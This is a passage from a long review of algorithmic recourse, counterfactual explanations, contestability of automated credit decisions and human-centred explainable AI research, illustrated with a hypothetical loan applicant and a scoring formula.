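They tested this on data about 30,000 credit card customers, training several models with different settings. Making the model use fewer features hardly affected its accuracy, but the median refused person with any recourse then had to move 39 percentiles instead of 20, and some people were left with no recourse at all. They had none because the model used a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. Recording only recent defaults would have removed this obstacle. In another experiment, they trained a model without data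 on people under 35. The median young adult then had to move 66 percentiles, compared with 14 when the data included young people. A lender could run such checks before it refuses anyone.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual describes what would have to be different but not how to achieve it. In their example, a lender requires a person's salary plus five times their bank balance to total at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to $225,000.

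They propose searching for the action that takes the least effort, taking its knock-on effects into account. On German credit data, the nearest counterfactual for one 32-year-old man was to be 38, while their method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 refused people, advice taken from counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than their method's advice with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. These figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and their assumptions about how features affect one another. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that needs only a map of the causal links, but offers a high probability of success instead of a guarantee.

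The loan applicant could be misled in the same way. If they repay €4,000 of debt a year, they will score 6.2 after one year, so advice to wait two years would leave them without a loan for a year longer than necessary.

### Why good advice can fail

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that an action that improves one feature can make another worse. Someone who changes employer to earn more resets their length of employment, which many lenders consider. If the letter mentioned only income, the applicant may not have known that length of employment mattered and could be refused again. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest also listing the features that must stay the same.

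The model may have changed by the time the applicant returns. Lenders retrain their models as the economy and their customers change, and earlier studies found that even retraining on the same data can invalidate advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that applicants can also invalidate advice by following it. Suppose an employer's model favours programmers who often post code on GitHub, and some rejected applicants respond by installing a tool that posts every day. Once retrained, the model no longer treats frequent posting as a sign of skill, and it rejects them again. Advice to get a master's degree is safer, because studying makes people better programmers. In simulations, counterfactual advice often failed in this way, while advice that targeted only the causes of a good outcome stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

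One technical reply is to give advice with a safety margin. If the lender might raise its threshold from 6 to 7, the applicant should repay all €10,000 instead of €6,667. But the applicant has to meet that margin, and *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that it can make recourse much more demanding. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could instead agree by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. This seems fairer, since the lender decides when to retrain its model. However, it would give lenders a reason to set short deadlines or ask for more than necessary.

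### Who chooses the counterfactual

The lender also decides which counterfactual the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate. The lender could tell them how to qualify for an expensive loan and never mention what a cheaper one would require. Counterfactuals also focus on features that are easy to change, so they can hide the fact that a decision depended mainly on something the person can't change, such as race. American lenders may give vaguer reasons in a refusal letter, but they are supposed to include whatever counted most.

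Even an honest lender would struggle to choose which counterfactual to give an applicant. To judge whether the applicant should look for a better job or pay off a debt, it would need to know about their health, family and plans, and few people want a lender to collect that information. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason. An applicant who is told that €10,000 more income would be enough still doesn't know whether the increase is necessary.

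Researchers have proposed showing people several options, asking them which features they can change, or letting them try changes themselves. The finance company Credit Karma already offers a simulator for credit scores. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist, because enough answers would reveal the model. With the loan formula, three answers are enough. Each of the three changes closes the same gap, so €10,000 more income has the same effect as €6,667 less debt or two more years of history. Anyone who guesses that the formula is a weighted sum can work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 1 and then predict every decision.

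That is a weak reason for showing only one option, because a few answers reveal far less about a complex network. A law could require the lender to state the smallest sufficient change for each feature it uses, or to say that there is none. Barocas and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that companies at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also think lawmakers should consider a stronger one, a legal duty to explain in the person's best interests, like the duty lawyers owe their clients.

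### Whether the decision was right in the first place

Recourse does not help the applicant who repaid the €10,000 last year, because the lender should already have approved the loan. Contesting a decision, unlike recourse, starts from the possibility that the decision was wrong.

Wachter and colleagues also meant counterfactuals to help people contest decisions. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have wrong data corrected, but a company may hold thousands of items about someone who has no idea which of them mattered. A counterfactual such as "If you had owed €3,333, we would have approved the loan" shows the applicant that the debt figure is worth checking. This is partly why their method ignores causal links between features. Someone who earns more will probably also save more, but a credit bureau's mistake about a debt doesn't change anyone's income. Treating features as independent therefore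 works better for finding errors than for advising applicants what to change. Even so, a counterfactual won't help an applicant find an error in the debt figure if the lender reports only the one about income.

Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that such explanations can't by themselves justify reversing a decision. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own principles, whether or not those are morally good. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is *normatively correct* if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Since the lender can't know who will repay, it sets a minimum probability of repayment. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from that minimum and the true probability of repayment given the person's true data.

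Suppose the lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, which corresponds to a score of 6, and people who score 4 have an 80 per cent chance. If the lender refuses 100 people who score 4, all the refusals are epistemically correct, because each person's chance of repaying is below the requirement. But about 80 of the refusals are normatively incorrect, because those people would have repaid, though nobody can tell in advance who they are.

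The real decision relies on an estimated probability and the data on file, and either may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues rank possible challenges by how strong a reason they give for reversal, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What went wrong | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts the model did not consider |
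| Epistemic contestability | The person's true data did not justify refusal | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about this person or someone similar | A counterfactual, or a rule found by Anchors, that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model estimates a wrong probability for this person or someone similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

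### An error somewhere nearby

People often notice that a model is faulty because an explanation contradicts common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Intuitively, two nearly identical applications should get the same answer, and asking for more money should not help. If so, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it might be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct.

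A LIME weight proves even less. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. One applicant has a true chance of 55 per cent, but the model estimates 90 per cent. A slightly richer applicant has a true chance of 60 per cent, but the model estimates 80 per cent. LIME would report that more income lowers the estimate. The model is wrong to treat income this way, but the lender is right to approve both people. Anchors, another explanation method, looks for a short rule that nearly always determines the decision for similar people. If that rule conflicts with a good reason for approval, it too shows only that the model errs for someone similar.

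The logic is sound, but the German example is more useful to the applicant than the ranking suggests. The tree classified 68 per cent of test cases correctly. Since 70 per cent of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been right more often. An absurd counterfactual is a good reason to ask how accurate the model is, though it doesn't prove that this refusal was wrong.

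### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose a different formula, 3 × income − 4 × debt + 1 × years of history, makes as few mistakes on past loans as the lender's. The applicant would have scored 6 under that formula and got the loan. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models of similar accuracy produce different results for the same person.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose training many models by the same procedure and telling people how many models reached each decision. They prove that if 70 of 100 models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, a model drawn at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of deciding wrongly. This is because 30 models are wrong if refusal is correct, and 70 are wrong if approval is correct.

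That figure describes the training procedure, not the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the model that refused the applicant is among the 70 that got it right. The formula also gives the same minimum of 10 per cent whether 10 or 90 models out of 100 would approve the applicant, although a refused applicant has a much better case if 90 would. Reporting the share of models that approve would be more useful. A close split is a good reason for a person to look at the file, and a refusal needs a justification when 90 comparable models would approve. Agreement among the models proves little, since they may all have been trained on the same faulty data.

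It is unclear how often this matters. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research in which models disagreed most about people close to the threshold, which disproportionately affected minority groups. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest, because good models can mostly agree even when there are many of them.

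### Wrong data and neglected facts

The applicant with the repaid debt has the simplest case. They must prove that they owe nothing, which they can do with a receipt, and show that the correct figure would change the result. They can show this with the lender's formula, which raises their score from 4 to 7 when the debt is corrected. The lender can hardly reply that its model is unreliable, since it used the model to refuse the loan.

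To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see the data used and to have "what-if" access, so that they can try a limited number of other values in the model. This access is closer to a counterfactual explanation than their criticism suggests. Both involve running the model on an altered file, but with what-if access the applicant chooses the alteration. A counterfactual explanation that happened to mention the debt would supply half the proof and show the applicant where to find the other half.

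A refusal can also be wrong because the model leaves out something relevant. The applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, or have a parent willing to guarantee the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues think a lender should consider such facts, because a belief should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that using more evidence does not, on average, lead to more normatively incorrect decisions.

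The proof works for a threshold of 50 per cent but not for stricter ones. Suppose 100 applicants each appear to have a 92 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender requires 90. It approves them all, and eight default. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 98 per cent chance and 50 with an 86 per cent chance. The lender now refuses the second group, of whom 43 would have repaid, and one person in the first group defaults. Wrong decisions rise from 8 to 44. The lender may still be better off, because a 90 per cent threshold makes sense if one default costs as much as nine good loans earn. More evidence helps the lender, given how it weighs costs, but may lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

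Applicants also choose which facts to send. Someone with a new contract will mention it, while someone about to lose their job probably won't. The lender therefore can't assume the facts it receives are representative, and an employee will have to check them. The lender has reason to ask for proof, but it should still take a signed contract into account.

The framework assumes that both sides want the same decision once they know the facts. A lender does want customers who repay, but an insurer that saves money by refusing care may have little interest in learning that a refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such conflicts to future work. They also set aside ethical objections, which fairness researchers already discuss widely. An applicant who thinks the age of their car should never count against them is making an ethical argument, which none of the three kinds of evidence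 would settle.

### Which evidence people can demand

European law gives the most support to people whose data is wrong. Article 15 of the GDPR lets them see the data, and Article 16 lets them have it corrected. In the United States, an applicant who is refused because of a credit report can get the report free and dispute errors with the bureau. No European provision expressly grants what-if access, though Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation can include it. The Bayreuth court came close to granting it when it ordered a credit agency to state what a woman's score would have been without each item.

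People can raise facts that a solely automated decision neglected, because Article 22 of the GDPR gives them the right to express their point of view. The Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants a similar right. Neither law obliges the lender to change its decision.

The right to learn about conflicting models is the most doubtful. Freiesleben and colleagues derive it from the right to an explanation and from Recital 71, which calls on companies to minimise the risk of errors but isn't binding. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) bases a similar proposal on the AI Act's provisions on accuracy, which will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Under this proposal, providers would have to tell deployers which people receive conflicting predictions, so a refused applicant would still depend on the lender to pass this on.

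People who successfully challenge a decision can also lose some of their protection. Wachter and colleagues noticed that if an employee reconsiders the case and makes a new decision, that decision is no longer solely automated, so the safeguards of Article 22 no longer apply to it. However, the Consumer Credit Directive still entitles loan applicants to an explanation when an employee makes the decision with the help of an automated assessment.

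## Human-centred explainable AI: starting from what people ask

Researchers who study feature attribution mostly start with a model and examine what software can work out about it. Human-centred researchers first ask who wants an explanation, why and in what setting, and then choose what to show them.

### How people explain things to one another

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

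One of his main findings is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the other thing the foil. A refused loan applicant who scored 4 may be thinking of someone the lender accepted, and the explanation for that score depends on who it is. Suppose a colleague has the same €10,000 debt and one year of credit history but earns €40,000, and so scored 6. Compared with the colleague, the reason is income. A sister with the same income and history but no debt scored 7, so compared with her, the reason is debt. A neighbour with the same income and debt but three years of history scored 6, so compared with the neighbour, the reason is history.

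American lenders can choose the comparison themselves. But according to Miller, applicants often already have one in mind, so lenders would do better to find out what it is.

Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect a complete list of causes. They are good at picking one or two from many, though cognitive biases influence the choice. A lender whose network uses 100 features also has to choose which to mention, and a letter that leaves out the repaid debt may feel natural.

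Miller found that explanations that give causes satisfy people more than explanations that give probabilities. "People with debts like yours default more often" is a weak explanation unless the lender also says why, for instance that repayments on an old loan leave less money for a new one. An employer can offer only the statistic if nobody knows the cause, as with the job candidates and their web browsers.

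Finally, explanations are social, because people fit them to what they think the listener already believes. The lender assumes that the applicant knows about the €10,000 debt and so may not mention it, but the applicant believes there is no debt. In a conversation they would probably discover the misunderstanding within a minute, but a letter gives the lender no chance to notice it.

These findings describe what people do and which explanations they find satisfying. A satisfying explanation can be false, and the findings don't establish what a decision-maker owes anyone.

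### The questions designers hear

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020) investigated what people ask about real AI products. They began with existing explanation methods and worked out which question each could answer. This gave them nine categories of question: the training data, the output, the system's performance, how the model works overall, why it gave a result, why it did not give another, what would happen if something changed, how to get a different result, and how to keep the same one.

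They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each. Most chose a product they knew well, listed the questions its users asked and went through cards showing the categories. The products included tools for doctors, supply-chain managers and chatbot users. The researchers collected 170 questions from about 1,000 minutes of recordings. The nine categories covered 124 of them. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change, what a term meant and what had happened to other people.

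"Why" questions came up for every product, usually after a surprising result. As Miller's account predicts, people wanted to know why they had not got the result they expected. One interviewee complained that LIME might attribute a garment's poor predicted sales to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

It also mattered whether people could act on the answer. A manager who learns that bad weather will delay a delivery can do nothing about it, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. Performance figures ranked low, especially for users without AI training. One designer called a confidence score of 67 per cent a "stupid and hard to use metric".

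Only three of the questions were about what would happen if something were different or how to get another result. This may not count against the research on counterfactual explanations, because most of the products helped professionals judge a recommendation. Someone who has just been refused a loan has a much more obvious reason to ask what would change the decision.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they heard about users' questions second-hand, and only from staff at a single company. Their list probably leaves out questions that users never put to the designers, including some they don't know to ask.

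### A page for the refused applicant

The next year, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the list into a four-step procedure. Designers first ask people what they want to know, why, and what a good answer would look like. They then group the questions and set priorities. Next, they work with the engineers to choose a technique for each group of questions. Finally, they draft the explanation, compare it with what people said they needed, and revise it.

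The researchers tried this with a team building software to predict patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospital admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses contributed 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each. The participant who contributed 12 had long experience of AI, and asked why a patient was at risk, what had worked for similar patients and whom the training data covered. She wanted to know the model's limits so she could tell when to rely on her own clinical experience instead.

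Participants' experience with AI affected the number and variety of questions they asked. Loan applicants usually know little about the technology, so they may not ask enough. The researchers suggest using the question bank as a checklist when a team can't interview many users, and a lender could also use it to prompt applicants. But the question bank's data category covers the data that trained the model. It has no separate category for questions about the applicant's own data, such as how much the system has recorded that they owe and where that information came from.

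Suppose the hypothetical lender interviews 100 refused applicants and ranks their questions by frequency, which the procedure allows. If 95 of them have correct files, only five have much reason to question the debt figure. That question would rank near the bottom, although the answer could get those five people their loans. The procedure also lets the team set priorities together, and here the team should base them on what is at stake.

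A bare SHAP explanation of the refusal would read: "Average score 9.5. Credit history −3, debt −1.5, income −1. Your score 4." The table compares it with a page that starts from the applicants' questions.

| What applicants ask | What the new page tells them | What the attributions tell them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did you refuse me? | You scored 4 and we lend from 6. Your income added 6 points and your credit history 1. Your debt took away 3. | Credit history counted most against you, then debt, then income. |
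| What do you have on file about me? | Income of €30,000, from your application. Debt of €10,000 and one year of credit history, from the credit bureau. | Nothing |
| What if I have already repaid the debt? | Send us the receipt. Without the debt you score 7, and we will approve the loan. | Debt lowered the score by 1.5, so 5.5 seems to be the score without it. |
| What could I do to qualify? | Any one of these is enough: €10,000 more income, €6,667 less debt or two more years of credit history. | No amounts |
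| Can anyone change the decision? | Software decided, but a loan officer can overrule it. Last year our officers reviewed 400 refusals and reversed 60. | Nothing |

The third row shows how a correct attribution can mislead an applicant without the lender intending it. An applicant who has repaid the debt might add 1.5 to 4, get 5.5 and conclude that correcting the file is pointless. But they should have scored 7, since the −1.5 only compares them with the average applicant.

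A lender could produce the new page with existing techniques. Even if its model is a neural network, the lender could fill in the third and fourth rows by rerunning the model. The second and fifth rows come from the lender's records and staff, which no method for explaining models examines.

### Explainable to whom?

Ehsan and Riedl (2020) introduced the term "human-centred explainable AI" in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. They argue that anyone who calls a system explainable should say to whom, since the engineer and the passenger of a self-driving car need different explanations. They illustrate this with Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river.

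Ehsan and Riedl wanted a program that had learned to play a game to explain its moves in plain English. They recorded people explaining their own moves and trained a neural network to produce similar sentences. In the first round, 12 players supplied 225 explanations. Another 53 people watched three game-playing programs, each with a different style of explanation, and were most satisfied with the network's style.

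For the second round, the researchers collected more than 2,000 explanations from 60 people and built two versions. The focused version used only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, which was all the playing program used. The complete version used the whole screen. In the right context, people preferred the more detailed explanations because these gave them a steadier picture of how the program behaved.

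This result should worry anyone who wants to use the technique to explain refusals. The complete version could cite a log or a lorry that had played no part in the program's choice. Ehsan and Riedl say that their method gives up an accurate view of the program's decision-making for speed, and they point out that people also give plausible reasons without access to what went on in their brains. This does little harm in a game. But a lender could train similar software on old letters from loan officers and send an applicant a human-sounding but false explanation, such as that their job was too insecure, when its formula doesn't consider jobs.

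Most of the paper sets out a research programme based on critical technical practice, an idea Ehsan and Riedl borrow from the AI researcher Phil Agre. In this practice, researchers identify their field's assumptions, notice what these neglect, and build technology that makes it central. One such assumption is that an explanation should persuade people to accept what the system recommends. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that designers should sometimes encourage reasonable scepticism instead.

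Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a hospital where software decides the order in which radiologists look at cases. If it gets the order wrong, an emergency patient may have to wait, so the radiologists need to be ready to disagree with it. Ehsan and Riedl leave open how to test whether an explanation makes people suitably sceptical. They also want the people concerned to take part in the design, and admit that this takes time and money and needs support at several levels of an organisation.

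A lender could apply the idea by replacing "We considered your application carefully", which encourages the applicant to accept the refusal, with "Please check these three figures", which gives them a reason to doubt it.

### Who did what, when and why

Ehsan and Riedl also noticed that explanations are usually designed for one person using one machine, while most important systems operate inside organisations. *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, a first-person essay in The Gradient, describes one such case. A technology company had built software to help security analysts find firewall openings that people had forgotten to close. It was accurate and explained its advice, but hardly anyone used it. The company assumed it needed better models and explanations.

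Interviews with the analysts revealed a different problem. They would be blamed if they followed bad advice from the software, and they had no proper way to challenge it. They wanted to see what colleagues had done with similar advice. According to the essay, use of the system rose sharply once the company showed them, though the essay gives no figures. The account comes from the researcher who proposed the solution. More use also doesn't prove better decisions, since the analysts may simply have felt safer sharing the blame.

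*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "social transparency" for showing who did what with an AI system, when and why. The researchers interviewed 29 people who used or worked on AI systems about an imagined scenario in which software suggests a price to a salesperson and the screen adds notes of this kind. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) reproduces the scenario. Adding the notes does not require changing the model. The researchers concluded that such notes could help people decide how far to trust the software, improve their decisions and help organisations act together. Because the participants were responding to a scenario, the study shows the benefits they expected, which still need testing in real work.

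For a loan officer, a note might read: "Lena approved an applicant with a score of 4 on 3 March because the bank confirmed that a listed debt had been repaid. The credit bureau was two months behind." This gives an officer a reason to phone the bank about the next such case, which a weight or Shapley value would not. However, officers may copy a colleague's mistake, a note may reveal too much about another customer, and managers may use the record to monitor staff.

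The researchers were thinking of people who work with AI, but decision subjects could use the same four facts. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam wanted to know whether anyone in Kraków had really examined their cases. A record of who had looked at each file, what they had done, when and why would have largely answered that question, if it had been kept honestly.

### What 330 principles add up to

In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 35 papers published before November 2023 that proposed principles specifically for human-centred explainable AI. They extracted 330 principles and sorted them into 43 types. Even in these papers, 137 principles were about the explanations and the algorithms behind them, while only 54 were about human factors such as people's knowledge, their biases and the setting.

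The reviewers define human-centred explainable AI as a design process that supports people's understanding through meaningful interaction suited to the context. On this view, no technique is human-centred in itself. SHAP might suit a data scientist but not an applicant, as in the table above. The review lists ten characteristics that explanations should have, including being accurate, appropriately simple, adaptable, interactive and traceable (people can see how the explanation came about).

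However, the definition requires only "one or more" of the ten characteristics, so a short, simple letter that gives the wrong reason would meet it. The reviewers made the list flexible because not every system can have every characteristic, and they expect some to conflict. In an emergency, for example, a timely explanation may matter more than a traceable one. Accuracy should be required when explaining a refusal, because an applicant can't use false reasons to contest the decision.

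Hughes and colleagues concede that the characteristics are hard to test. Nobody has a reliable measure of whether an explanation is "appropriately simple", and designers have little guidance on which characteristics a given system needs. Sorting the principles also took judgement, and when an independent coder repeated the work, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

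Practice also lags behind the advice. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on how to present explanations and described user-centred design as "relatively underexplored" in explainable AI. They found that developers often treat presentation as secondary, and built an online platform to guide designers.

### Whose questions count

A serious criticism of this research is that it has paid more attention to people who work with AI than to people whose lives it affects. The studies above give this some support, since their participants were designers, clinicians, game players and people who use or build AI at work. The hospital team asked doctors and nurses what they wanted to know about a patient's risk, but didn't interview patients.

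The larger review can't show how common this is, because it sorts users by expertise. Fifteen of its 35 papers concern non-experts, but a non-expert may be a refused customer or someone trying out a cycling app. Fifteen papers deal with healthcare, one with human resources, and none lists lending as its field. Existing techniques may also suit applicants poorly. Dhar and colleagues match six groups of methods, most of them for language software, to the people each group serves best. They recommend only counterfactuals for decision subjects.

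Researchers in the field can reply that designers following their approach are already supposed to ask who is affected, so the remedy is to follow it properly. Eleven of the 330 principles call for involving users and other stakeholders, and one calls for checking whether a solution that helps one group harms another. This is a good answer to the charge that the approach itself is flawed, but it doesn't remove the commercial incentive to serve operators first, which Mansi and colleagues pointed out. Regulators could counter that incentive by asking lenders for evidence that refused applicants had tested the letter.

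### Explanations people do not look for

Starting from people's questions also assumes that they want answers. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that people look for information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more, and that they often misjudge all three. The paper bases this argument on earlier psychology research, not a new experiment. It is mainly concerned with AI agents that may overwhelm people with explanations while carrying out long tasks.

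It still fits the refused applicant well. Someone who thinks that nothing can be done won't read on, and someone who feels ashamed of the refusal may avoid the details. An applicant who is sure that a low income was the problem may look no further and never discover the wrong debt figure. This is another reason to explain without waiting for a request, as the consumer federation BEUC proposes, and to put the figures that the applicant should check near the top of the page.

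A company would be mistaken to use the same argument to explain less, on the grounds that few people ask. People can underestimate how much an explanation would help them, and those refused because of an error have the most to lose if they do.

Beretta and Rinzivillo also describe explanations that make people feel in control when they can do nothing. This is close to the criticism that an explanation designed to satisfy people can pacify them. A refused applicant who receives a friendly and detailed account may give up a complaint they would have won. The Frogger study shows how this could happen without bad intention. The researchers measured people's satisfaction in the first round and asked in the second, among other things, whether the explanations seemed human and inspired confidence, but a false explanation can score well on all of these measures.

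Researchers have tried to address this. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the research, lists finding the pitfalls of existing explanation methods as one of the main tasks of human-centred work. Ehsan and Riedl's call for scepticism has the same aim, and eight of the principles in the 2026 review are about letting people question an explanation. Another is that designers should warn people when an explanation does not describe causes, so that they don't draw the wrong conclusions. A lender that sent the SHAP list could do this by adding: "These figures compare you with our average applicant. They do not show how your score would change if you had no debt."

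Such a warning prevents one known misunderstanding, and designers will find others only if they test whether people make mistakes as well as whether they are satisfied. The lender could give volunteers an invented file that still lists a debt they are told they have repaid, show half of them the SHAP list and half the new page, and count how many in each group find the error and ask for a correction. If people liked the list better but found fewer errors with it, the lender should still send the new page.

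## Experiments on people who receive explanations

Experiments on explanations put participants in one of two roles. Some act as decision subjects, usually by reading about a refusal and rating how fair it was. Others act as operators, who get advice from software and then decide for themselves. The same explanation can make a refusal seem fairer to an applicant and make a loan officer less likely to notice that the refusal was wrong.

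### Whether an explanation makes a refusal seem fairer

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation. One lists each feature's influence, like a feature attribution. Another states how much each feature would have to change, like a counterfactual. A case-based explanation describes the most similar person in the training data, and a demographic one gives statistics for people of the same age, sex or income. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, each for an invented bad outcome such as a refused loan, a missed promotion or a frozen bank account.

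The first online experiment had 325 participants in five groups of 65. Each group read 12 cases, with either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation significantly affected only the ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, in the loan cases, whether the process was fair.

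In the second experiment, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style of explanation. The style had a clearer effect than in the first experiment, and case-based explanations did worst, especially compared with counterfactual ones. In one case-based explanation, an insurer denies Sarah its cheapest price because a similar driver, Claire, had an accident the following year. People interviewed in the laboratory had objected that someone else's failure may have had its own causes.

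Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and attend to the facts of the case instead. People may also have firm views on which factors should count, and every style used the same factors. Differences between styles are easier to notice when people see them side by side. But the experiments differ less than they seem to. Judging by the reported statistics, style accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings of the loan process when people saw one style, and about 8 per cent when they saw all four. Most refused applicants get a single letter, so the 3 per cent figure is probably the better guide.

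People who said they understood the process were more likely to say that the person deserved the outcome. The correlation was 0.36, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers had not expected it. A letter that makes a refusal feel deserved is harmless if the refusal was correct, but it does damage if the refusal was wrong because the applicant had already repaid the €10,000 debt.

### Adding a reviewer or an appeal

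European law combines explanations with human intervention and the right to contest a decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested all three together. Their 267 participants read that a bank had refused a loan to someone called Kim, who wanted to buy a house or go on holiday. The researchers randomly varied three other things:

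- Some participants saw the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. The rest saw only which information the bank had requested.
- In some versions, an employee checked the decision if the software's confidence was low. In the others, no employee was involved.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and send more information, or could ask a new person to decide afresh.

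The explanation improved ratings of the information Kim received, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.22, so it accounted for 22 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. This result confirms an earlier experiment. The chance to appeal improved ratings of the procedure, with an effect size of 0.14, and the two kinds of appeal worked equally well. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. In an unplanned analysis, participants thought the process was slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved.

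Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did. A company that wants its refusals to seem fair should therefore probably offer an appeal before it improves the wording of its letters. But even with an appeal, most people did not feel that Kim had been heard. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice was −1.84 without an appeal, and −0.81 or −0.65 with one.

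Participants rated the offer of an appeal without learning the outcome, so a bank that let everyone appeal and then rejected every appeal would have received the same scores.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI: A Survey of User Studies for Model Explanations* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 97 user studies and reports no positive effect of explanations on how fair people think a system is. This can be reconciled with Kim's case, because people can find an explanation thorough and also find in it grounds to object to the system.

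### What people say they want

For *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025), Lui, Lamb and Durodola surveyed 62 members of the public and 37 employees of British banks. Among the public, 98.4 per cent said that customers are entitled to an explanation when a bank refuses them a loan. Among the bank employees, 86.5 per cent agreed that customers should have a mandatory right to an explanation after an automated refusal, and 51.3 per cent thought this right should take priority over trade secrets.

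Among the public, 83 per cent wanted the explanation to include a full list of the criteria and 82 per cent wanted it to include the bank's concerns about the application, but only 43 per cent wanted to know what part AI had played. Most preferred to get the explanation by email, and 7 per cent would accept it from a chatbot.

These figures do not show how much refused applicants want explanations, because the researchers recruited members of the public through email and social media and did not look for people whom a bank had turned down. The two surveys had different questions and different respondents, so the size of each sample has to be judged separately. Lui and colleagues instead defend their sample size by adding the surveys together, which gives 99 people, one short of a recommended minimum of 100.

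With support at 98 per cent, a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse the result. A bigger problem is that saying yes takes no effort, so an applicant who wants an explanation in principle may still never ask for one.

### What explanations do to an operator's decisions

Many early experiments found that people made more accurate decisions when software explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in this evidence. In the studies they examined, the software alone was more accurate than people, even when people had its help. In one study, participants guessing people's income category were right 65 per cent of the time alone and 73 per cent with the software, but the software alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Under these conditions, anything that persuades people to agree with the software improves the results, even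 if they don't understand the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and software performed about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the software's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words chosen by LIME. About 100 people took part in each condition.

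On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the software alone 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when the software showed its confidence, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding the highlights made no significant difference to accuracy on this task or the other two. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

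On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the software's top answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the software's mistakes there without help.

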